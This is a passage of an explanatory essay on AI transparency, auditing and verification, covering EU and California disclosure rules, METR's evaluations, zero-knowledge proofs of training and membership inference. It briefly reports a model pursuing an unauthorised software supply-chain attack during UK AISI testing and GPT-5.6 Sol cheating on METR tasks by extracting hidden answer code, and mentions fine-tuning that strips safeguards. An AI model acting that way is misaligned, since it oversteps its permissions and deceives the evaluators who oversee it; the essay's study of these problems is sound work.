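All these evaluators depended on the developer's consent. Laws can instead specify who must receive which version of the record, as they now do in the European Union and California.

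The EU's code of practice has a chapter on safety and security for the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers that sign it give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they put it on the market, redacted only where national security law requires. They submit this report without being asked, whereas they provide most items on the documentation form described earlier only on request. Firms that build on the model receive what they need to understand its abilities and limits. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Developers may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

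The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless a developer's model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce the rules for these models from 2 August 2026.

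California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a model. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

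| Reader | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | The full risk report, with further documentation on request | Summaries of the largest developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports of serious incidents |
| Firms that build on the model | Its abilities and limits, and how to integrate it | Nothing beyond what the public gets |
| Public | A summary of the risk report, where necessary | The release report and, from the largest developers, the risk framework, with explained redactions |

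The EU gives its official reader the full report at once. In California, the developer keeps the unredacted text until someone with legal authority demands it, so the law deters dishonest redactions only if developers expect such a demand. The law also relies on developers to keep the original unchanged. With little effort, a developer could make any later change detectable by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the full text at the same time as the redacted version.

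Auditors could fill gaps in both SB 53 and the EU code. Brundage and colleagues point out that SB 53 doesn't cover harms such as emotional dependence on AI, and that the EU code covers them only in part. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition says it wants auditors to investigate AI developers' compliance with the law, much as accounting firms examine finances.

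Regulators can also demand documents under older laws. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

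The FTC chooses what to ask for, and the companies can't simply leave the process, though they can contest a demand. But the FTC is a confidential reader too, because federal law generally protects what it collects in an investigation. The public may therefore learn little unless the agency brings or settles a case. The FTC's inquiry is also narrower than an auditor's because it looks for unfair or deceptive practices. A company that accurately described an alarming weakness might not have deceived anyone.

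### Problems with trusting the reader

An auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to be lenient, especially if the company can choose another one next year. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts to keep companies from choosing a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

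METR already works without payment from developers, but its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR needs these companies' goodwill to do its next evaluation. AVERI isn't entirely detached either. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, according to The Decoder, and two of that company's staff helped write a plan that recommends a larger role for insurers. AVERI has also received donations from employees of leading AI companies. Philanthropic money draws suspicion as well. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research.

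These arguments became more urgent in late 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If each company hires its own auditor, the deal will recreate the incentive that worries Brundage and colleagues.

Confidentiality terms can do more harm than payment, because readers can't see what is missing. The table shows how much control companies had over three of METR's publications.

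| Evaluation | What METR saw | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | The unredacted report, internal evidence, one employee interview | Anthropic reviewed the text first and changed nothing |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | The model's raw reasoning, and information about internal incidents | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Four companies' internal use of AI, 2026 | Their most capable internal models, and private information about how they used and monitored them | No approval of the whole report, but each company could redact its own information or withdraw silently |

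In its account of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says that METR and OpenAI both understood OpenAI's review as a check for confidential material, and that METR didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR had more editorial independence in its evaluation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Even so, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a hospital choosing a supplier would want to compare them.

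The right to withdraw silently is the most troubling term. A company that disliked the findings could have left before approving the release of its private information, and the public might never have known that it took part. All four companies stayed, but if this arrangement became standard, published evaluations would come disproportionately from companies with little to hide. Auditors could reduce the problem by announcing each evaluation at the start, as medical researchers register their trials, so that people would notice if no report appeared.

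Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors under the White House deal. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and might benefit from stricter entry rules, but the question is fair. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms. The developers seem to prefer something closer to the industry. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body to test models before release, and Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a counterpart to FINRA, the American securities industry's own regulator.

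State testers need checking too. In October 2026, UK AISI published an analysis of one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain. Publishing the analysis was a good sign, but the incident shows that an evaluator can become a source of risk when it handles a dangerous model.

Finally, an honest and independent auditor may still be unable to answer the question. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider either figure robust. More access wouldn't necessarily have helped, because part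 of the difficulty was deciding what the test should measure.

### When rivals share no trusted reader

Two rival states may not find an auditor that both trust with their secrets. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, neither would want the other's inspectors reading its weights or training code. Nuclear arms control has the same problem, because inspectors want to confirm that a warhead awaiting dismantlement is real, but its owner can't let them learn its design.

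In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution in which a machine fires neutrons through the warhead at an array of detectors, each of which counts the neutrons that reach it. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the owner loads each detector with a secret starting count that cancels the pattern out.

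Suppose 1,200 neutrons would reach one detector through a genuine warhead and 2,100 would reach another. The owner sets the first detector's starting count to 3,800 and the second's to 2,900. After the test, every detector shows about 5,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. If the object is a fake that lets 1,500 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector shows about 5,300. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is typically around 70, so a difference of 300 stands out. The starting counts must vary randomly in the same way as real counts, because otherwise the amount of variation would reveal something about the design.

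The owner could try to hide the fake by loading 3,500 instead of 3,800. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one the inspector picked from a deployed missile. The owner supplies two sealed sets of detectors that should be identical, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on which object. If the doctored set is placed behind the genuine warhead, it shows 4,700 and exposes the fraud. The owner has a one in two chance of escaping each test, so the chance of escaping ten independent tests is less than one in a thousand. Researchers demonstrated the physics in 2016 with arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads.

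AI agreements would be harder to verify in one important way, because a limit on training requires evidence that something hasn't happened anywhere in a country, while the warhead test only shows that two objects match. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on, and that developers keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and ask for the training record that explained each fingerprint. They could check a record by repeating a short stretch of the training on computers that both sides trusted. Governments would also have to track who owned the chips, since inspectors couldn't check chips in a data centre they didn't know about.

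Another obstacle is that American companies design many of the most advanced chips, so China would have good reason to doubt the chips' attestations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) therefore recommends several largely independent checks, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. To cheat, a state would have to defeat all of them at once. Much of this technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to break it.

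AAL-4 would bring similar methods into auditing, including having several independently chosen teams inspect sites at short notice, taking sample chips apart to look for tampering, and paying whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues call its results "treaty-grade" and think governments would probably have to take part.

States could most easily use these methods to enforce rules about what inspectors can measure, such as how much computing power a training run used. A treaty that required models to be safe would need someone to judge what counts as safe, and the two sides would again have to agree on whom to trust with the evidence.

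## The case for full openness

If a developer published everything about a model, anyone could examine the evidence, so people wouldn't have to agree on a trusted reader. Advocates of full openness think selective disclosure leaves the most important choice, which facts to reveal, to the party with the most to hide. All eight statements in the hospital's credential may be true, but the developer chose the auditor and presumably had a say in what to test. If the auditor never tested for dosing errors, the credential can't cover them.

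### Publishing the best of many scores

A developer can also mislead people by choosing which true results to publish. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and its ranking is influential in the industry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there, and that the public saw only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. No academic lab tested any privately during the study period.

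Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because some will score higher by chance. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average.

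Arena, which runs the site, replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It also said that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a developer who picks the highest score is exploiting such random differences. Arena's better argument was that votes keep coming in after a model's release, so the advantage from a lucky early score shrinks. It estimated the remaining gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but these depended on how much they assumed the versions differed. Many of these researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

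Arena, also known as LMArena, promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than ten models at once. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that Arena was still ignoring the main issue, which is that leaving scores unpublished rewards companies for gaming the system and hides useful information about how well they build models. Arena published its ranking code and some of its data so that anyone could audit the leaderboard, but outsiders could not audit the unpublished scores.

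Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those from private tests. This could work on a leaderboard, because its operator sees every attempt, but it is harder to enforce elsewhere. A developer could hire four auditors and show the hospital only the most flattering report. Cryptography could expose the omission only if the developer had committed to all four audits beforehand.

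### Four degrees of openness

People call a model "open" when its developer has published anything from one file to the full history of the project.

**Open weights** let anyone run the model. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December, so that customers can run it on their own hardware or train it further on their own data. If the hospital had suitable computers, it could answer its original question by running a model like this. It would know exactly which version was running, and patients' notes would never leave the building. But the weights reveal little about how a developer made a model. Amazon says it kept the tasks in its own benchmark out of the training data, and nobody can confirm that from the weights alone.

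**Open data** lets people examine what a model learned from. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model whose training datasets can all be downloaded, with a list of their versions and licences.

Open code shows how the developer turned the data into a model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with the training code, the settings, the proportion of each kind of data, and copies of the model from every major stage of training.

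The open lab Marin follows an **open process**, sharing its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it works. For its 32-billion-parameter model, it logged the settings, code versions, datasets and results of every step, even when it had to restart training or change the model's design, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

These examples overlap. Apertus, for instance, also publishes its code. Most releases disclose much less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open models and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

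| What the developer makes available | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| An interface only | The model's answers to their own prompts |
| Weights | Whether a result holds up when others repeat the test on the same version, how the model works internally, and whether more training brings back abilities the developer tried to remove |
| Data | Whether the training data included test questions, personal records or illegal material |
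| Code | How the developer filtered the data, and whether the same method produces a similar model |
| Process | Which experiments failed and what the developer changed along the way |

### What outsiders miss without deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares testing a model only through its interface to judging software without reading the code. It contrasts this black-box access with white-box access, in which an auditor can also study the weights and calculations inside the model. A white-box auditor can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and use that to search efficiently for prompts that make the model misbehave. Some of these prompts look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to try them.

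Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. Through an interface, the auditor can pose as a conservative in some conversations and a liberal in others, but finding no difference shows only that the model didn't pander in those conversations. An auditor with white-box access could look for any trace of the user's politics in the model's internal values. If there is none, the model can't be adapting its answers to the user's politics. This evidence is still imperfect, because the auditor may have missed a trace.

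*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because it shows how the system behaves, and that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to have more than the minimum. They also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

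However, a developer can give an auditor all of this confidentially. Casper and colleagues suggest providing access through interfaces that run an auditor's analysis without letting anyone copy the weights, and in secure rooms at the developer's offices. The case for publication therefore rests on benefits that a confidential audit can't provide.

One argument for full openness is that it allows replication. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a closed model can change or disappear at any time. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them. Researchers also can't tell whether a closed system's behaviour comes from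 the model or from hidden instructions, filters and search tools around it. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for some purposes, such as showing that a task is possible or producing a solution that people can check.

Fuller openness also allows experiments on training. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Pythia, a family of 16 open models all trained on the same data in the same order. Researchers can change one thing about the training and see the effect.

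Publication also lets people find problems that nobody was looking for. Casper and colleagues cite two studies that found previously overlooked hateful and sexual content, including material related to child abuse, in widely used training datasets. An audit or a proof covers what somebody thought to check, but when the data is open, anyone with a different question can investigate it.

Advocates also value equal access and independence. METR could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol only with OpenAI's approval, but a researcher who downloads a model's weights needs no approval and can't lose access for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Closed developers can choose whom to help, often without telling anyone. Only two of the 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* disclosed whether they gave some outsiders special access, and to how many. Open weights don't make access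 fully equal, though, because running a large model takes expensive hardware.

### How much developers publish

Stanford researchers and others compile the index by answering 100 yes-or-no questions about each company, such as whether it discloses the computing power used in training. Two researchers score each answer separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies can then correct or add to the record, and their changes raised the average score by almost ten points.

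The average recently fell from 58 to 40, almost back to its 2023 level of 37. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 questions were new in 2025 and only nine stayed the same. But some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

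Companies that release their weights scored higher on average, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released weights and finished in the bottom half, while Writer kept its weights secret and scored 72. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company cares about it rather than pressures across the industry. IBM's score supports this, although IBM mainly sells to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask how a supplier built its model.

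A company that publishes by choice can also stop. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's questions to 41 open releases. Those with open weights but little else met an average of 5.19 requirements, and those that also opened their data and code met 16.07. Part of this gap is automatic, because some of the questions are about data and code. The changes over time are more informative. From one release to the next in the same family, the score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta listed the data sources for the first Llama model and their proportions, but its later reports had no equivalent list.

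None of the 41 releases, and none of the 13 companies in the index, adequately reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate their models. A model trained on the test questions can get a good score without being good at the task. With open training data, outsiders can measure the overlap themselves.

### What openness can cost

Nobody can take back published weights. Amazon could release a safer version of Ergo, but it couldn't delete the copies that people had already downloaded. The same permanence lets scientists repeat one another's experiments, so it is hard to have that benefit without the risk.

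People can also remove a published model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models. A developer that runs its own model can refuse such training or cut off a customer who misuses the model. Published weights can also help people attack closed models. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts that researchers had developed on an open model.

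Keeping a model's weights secret may not delay misuse for long if another developer soon releases an equally capable open model. Mozilla puts open models about four months behind closed ones. But four months could matter a lot if people need the time to repair software that the model can break into.

Open data can also expose people who never agreed to appear in it. If a developer trained a model on patients' notes, publishing the notes would let outsiders check the training but would violate the patients' privacy. Similarly, when abuse material was discovered in public datasets, anyone else could have found it too.

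Finally, publishing a lot of information about a model doesn't necessarily help anyone understand it. The hospital could download everything published about Apertus and still not know whether it gives adult doses for children. Of the 14 most open releases that Islam and Zaman studied, none adequately reported which languages the training data contained and in what proportions, although researchers with access to the data could work this out. A doctor would learn more from one accurate page about dosing errors than from terabytes of training data, but openness allows somebody else to write that page if the developer won't.

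### Where the two sides agree

Many defenders of openness accept limits on it. Anyone who downloads Apertus must first agree to an acceptable use policy, and the developers use the same system to send updates. Mozilla praises a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori-language speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

Many defenders of selective disclosure accept that developers should have to publish some things. Anthropic, for example, keeps its weights secret but endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data whether or not they release the weights. Security doesn't always require secrecy either, since eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, disclose how they protect their weights from theft.

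The two sides still disagree about whether to disclose some basic facts. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have recently called for openness with the public, and suggests that they start by publishing how much computing power went into each model. The companies already know these figures, so publishing them would take almost no work. But Anthropic redacted such a figure from its pilot sabotage report, and METR accepted the redaction.

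## Disclosing facts about training data

A figure for computing power fits on one line. Training data consists mostly of other people's writing and pictures, often with facts about their lives, so a developer may be unable to publish it even if it wants to. Most disputes are therefore about narrower facts. Suppose a novelist suspects that the hospital's developer trained its model on her book. Depending on who is asking, any of four claims might matter:

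1. The developer used her novel.
2. The developer didn't use her novel.
3. The data as a whole had some property, such as containing no patient records.
4. This model came from this dataset.

The developer need only point to one moment in training when the novel went in to show that it used the novel, but it has to account for all the training data to show that it didn't.

Searching a dataset is the easier half of that job. Suppose the developer hashes every document, sorts the hashes from smallest to largest, and commits to the sorted list. If the novel's hash is 57, and the developer opens two neighbouring entries, 41 and 63, the novel isn't on the list. (Real hashes are much longer.) This exact search misses a copy with one comma changed, so a useful search has to look for similar text, and somebody has to decide how similar a text must be to count as a match.

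Connecting the list to the model is the harder part. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, points out that a developer could first train on material it had scraped privately and then train on the trust's data. Its statements about the trust's data would be true, but the model would also have learned from the scraped material. A proof of absence therefore needs a record of every change to the weights, and the developer has to commit to that record before anyone asks about the novel. Otherwise it could write a record that leaves the novel out.

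### Checking a record of training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this problem "proof-of-training-data". In its method, the developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and the weight snapshots saved during training. The verifier could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

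A model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and the effect then fades. A verifier can therefore test snapshots of the model on 1% of the data to see whether each one really followed the data that the developer says came before it. These tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The developer must also calculate the random seed from hashes of the data. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data, so if the developer later changes one letter in one document, the order comes out completely different and no longer matches the snapshots.

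This method doesn't help the novelist much. The verifier sees all the data and weights, and can't test for documents it doesn't know about. Repeating parts of the training run can expose undeclared data, but would probably miss a modest amount hidden in a few places. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update to the weights instead of occasional snapshots. Each entry holds hashes of the data used and a fingerprint of the weights before and after, and signatures chain the entries together so that nobody can drop or reorder them. The system also repeats a random 1% of the updates to confirm that the declared data produces the recorded change. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19%.

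In their tests, the method caught nearly every attempt to insert enough text to poison a model. One novel is much less text than that. An update in Choi and colleagues' experiments used 491,520 tokens, enough for most novels, so a developer might fit the whole book into a single update. A 1% sample would almost always miss that update, as with spot checks on a model's replies. Liu and Sharma's full protection also requires a verifier who can see the training data, and their fast version relies on a disguised signing program and assumes the trainer can't forge or alter it.

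### Proving it without showing the data

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a two-stage system that keeps both the data and the weights secret.

In the first stage, the developer commits to every item in its dataset and to the final weights. It then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that training on those items, in an order set by public random numbers, produced those weights. In the second stage, anyone can propose a question that a program could answer about the data or the weights. The developer runs the program and publishes the answer, with a proof that the program ran on the committed data and weights.

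For a copyright question, the program turns each training image into a list of numbers describing its content and compares that list with the one for the rightsholder's image. The proof shows that none of the training images' lists are close to the rightsholder's. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost at $108 for a set of 1,020 flower photographs, or about 10 cents an image. At that price, checking a billion images would cost more than $100 million, though a developer could presumably reuse some of the work for the next rightsholder.

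Because the first stage covers every update, this can prove that particular data was not used in the training. But if the training starts from a public model that somebody else trained, the proof doesn't cover that model's training data. A fixed similarity threshold may also miss a close paraphrase, or flag two photographs of the same kind of flower. ZkAudit doesn't protect against deliberately corrupted data either.

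The models are also small. For an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. The arithmetic that the proofs need barely reduced accuracy. A skin disease classifier was right 38.5% of the time when trained with it and 39.0% when trained normally.

Proofs like these also disclose some trade secrets. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training generally expose the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which procedure the developer claims to have followed.

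A developer can also follow the procedure correctly and still bias the result. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of trying many random seeds and keeping the one that produces the developer's preferred model. It proposes proving instead that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one for the data. This works for convex problems, in which any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall, but training a neural network isn't a convex problem.

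#### Language models

Most work on proving training steps for language models has focused on fine-tuning. A common method called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, so there is much less to prove. According to Xia and colleagues, a system called VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a thousand steps would take roughly 34 to 69 hours.

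*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents another design, suited to claims about the data as a whole. The developer commits to a policy that specifies which examples it may use and sets quotas. If the developer swaps in a forbidden example or exceeds a quota, it can't produce a valid proof. The verifier doesn't learn which examples the developer used, though the developer can reveal rough totals. It could show the hospital, for instance, that at most a tenth of the examples came from a particular clinic.

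Such a proof is only as reliable as the labels on the examples. It can show that every document carried a licence, but not that whoever granted the licence owned the document. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for systems that certify where data came from. These systems can confirm that a program fetched a weather report from a certain website, but not that the report is accurate.

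Fine-tuning is also the smaller part of the novelist's problem, because her book was probably used in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from trillions of words. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to cover pre-training too. Before training began, the developer would publish one hash that fixed its dataset, starting weights and architecture. Network devices would record the traffic between the training machines, and an auditor would pick training steps at random for the developer to prove. The proofs would cover the rounded decimals the chips used, rather than a whole-number version of them.

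They estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mainly because the chips would have to give exactly the same result every time. They expect a working prototype to take about three years. Nobody has measured these costs on a complete system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or the reinforcement learning that usually follows pre-training.

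#### Differential privacy

A patient may care less about whether a developer used her record than about whether anyone could extract it from the model. A developer can reduce that risk by training with differential privacy. At each training step, the developer computes how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change that is too large, and adds random noise to the total. If the maximum length of a change is 1 and an example would move two weights by 3 and 4, the change has length 5, so the developer divides both by 5 to get 0.6 and 0.8.

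A proof is useful here because nobody can reliably tell from a finished model whether the developer did all this, and skipping the noise makes a model more accurate. The verifier also has to know that the noise was random, because a developer who chose the noise could cancel it out. Xia and colleagues report that the VeriDP system proves the shrinking and the noise for models of up to 11.2 million parameters, in 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on a single processor core. At the slower rate, one pass through a million records would take 98 days.

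The proof doesn't show whether the developer was entitled to use the records. The noise that hides a patient's record also hides traces of a book, so the novelist may find it harder to show that the model was trained on their work.

### Proving a result rather than a history

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), the developer proves how the finished model performs on a test instead of proving the training steps. The auditor first decides what to measure and which results would be acceptable. The developer then commits to the finished weights. The auditor reveals the test passages only after this commitment, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the developer proves the committed model's result.

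The usual measure is the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took, since the developer only has to prove one run of the finished model. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, Liang and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds of proving, after a one-off commitment that takes two to three and a half minutes. At 13 billion parameters, proving takes 131 seconds. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They timed the main operations separately on made-up numbers and added up the times, and they haven't yet timed a complete proof for a real model.

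The system proves very little about the training data, even though its name stands for a proof of training. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which extra training on biomedical text cut a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, which means the typical probability it gave to the right word rose from about 27% to 37%. An auditor who saw such a drop could reasonably conclude that the developer had trained on something biomedical, but couldn't tell which articles the developer had used or whether it had permission to use them.

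The novelist could ask for the model's loss on one of her chapters. The proof would guarantee that the loss was reported correctly, but she would still have to work out what a low loss meant. The loss couldn't prove that her book was absent from the training data, because a model can learn from a book without memorizing much of its text.

The figures in the table were collected by Liang and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues, except for the ZkAudit time, which comes from the ZkAudit paper. The systems ran on different machines, so small differences mean little. Kaizen, an earlier system, also proves every step of training.

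| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | Each training step, then answers to audit questions | 3.5 million parameters | Up to 328 seconds per image, per step |
| Kaizen | Each training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |
| VeriDP | The limit and the noise at each step | 11.2 million | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example |
| VeriLoRA | Each fine-tuning step | 13 billion, mostly frozen | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
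| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's loss on the auditor's text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

The two systems that handle billions of parameters are the two that leave out pre-training, where most of the disputed data is.

### Guessing from the model's behaviour

An outsider can also look for traces of a document without the developer's help. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed how someone who can only query a model might tell whether a particular record was in its training data. They trained a second model to recognise how the first model's answers differ between examples it was trained on and examples it wasn't. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, so being in it reveals that someone was a patient.

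A method like this can be a serious threat to privacy even if it is sometimes wrong. But to use it as evidence against a developer in court, one needs to know how often it wrongly indicates that a developer used someone's data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) argues that nobody can measure this error rate for a commercial model. The novelist would need to know how the same model would respond to her book if it had been trained without it. She doesn't have the rest of the training data, and training such a model would cost far too much.

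The obvious substitutes don't work well. Novels published after the developer stopped collecting data mention newer things, and the model may assign them a lower probability than her book for that reason alone. Her unpublished drafts are also a poor comparison, because publishing a book changes the rest of the internet. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and might as easily have picked Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the Potter version, because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter.

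*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) reports that tests that correctly identify a training example often also flag similar examples that the developer never used. A developer's lawyer could easily show a judge a few of these mistakes to argue that the test's result in the current case is unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The first is a canary, a random string that a publisher plants in its own pages. Suppose a newspaper hides a random nine-digit number in the code of an article, and all billion possible numbers are later ranked by the probability the model assigns to each. If the developer never used the page, the hidden number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so its chance of landing in the top 1,000 is one in a million. The newspaper can calculate this without knowing anything else about the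 training data.

A watermark spreads a similar signal through the text itself by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret key. Tests can detect this signal in a model even when only 5% of its training text is watermarked. Finally, someone can get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Canaries and watermarks help only people who added them before the developer collected the text, so a novelist whose book came out in 1998 can only try to extract passages from the model. If she succeeds, she has strong evidence that the developer trained on those passages, though perhaps from a copy on somebody else's website. If she fails, she learns very little. None of the three methods can show that a developer did not use a particular text.

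### Summaries for the public

Laws can require developers to describe their training data without requiring them to prove the description is accurate. In July 2025, the European Commission published a template for these descriptions, which applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU. Developers name the large public datasets they used, say whether they licensed data from rightsholders and whether they used their own customers' data, and describe any synthetic data. For text scraped from the web, they list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer.

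Developers don't have to list individual works in the template. If a large pirate library appears in the list of domains, the novelist has good reason to be suspicious, but she can't conclude anything from its absence, because the developer is allowed to leave out nine in ten domains. The figures for quantity are also vague, since one of the boxes a developer can tick covers anything from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text.

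Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. The template has therefore had little testing on older models, including many that are already the subject of lawsuits.

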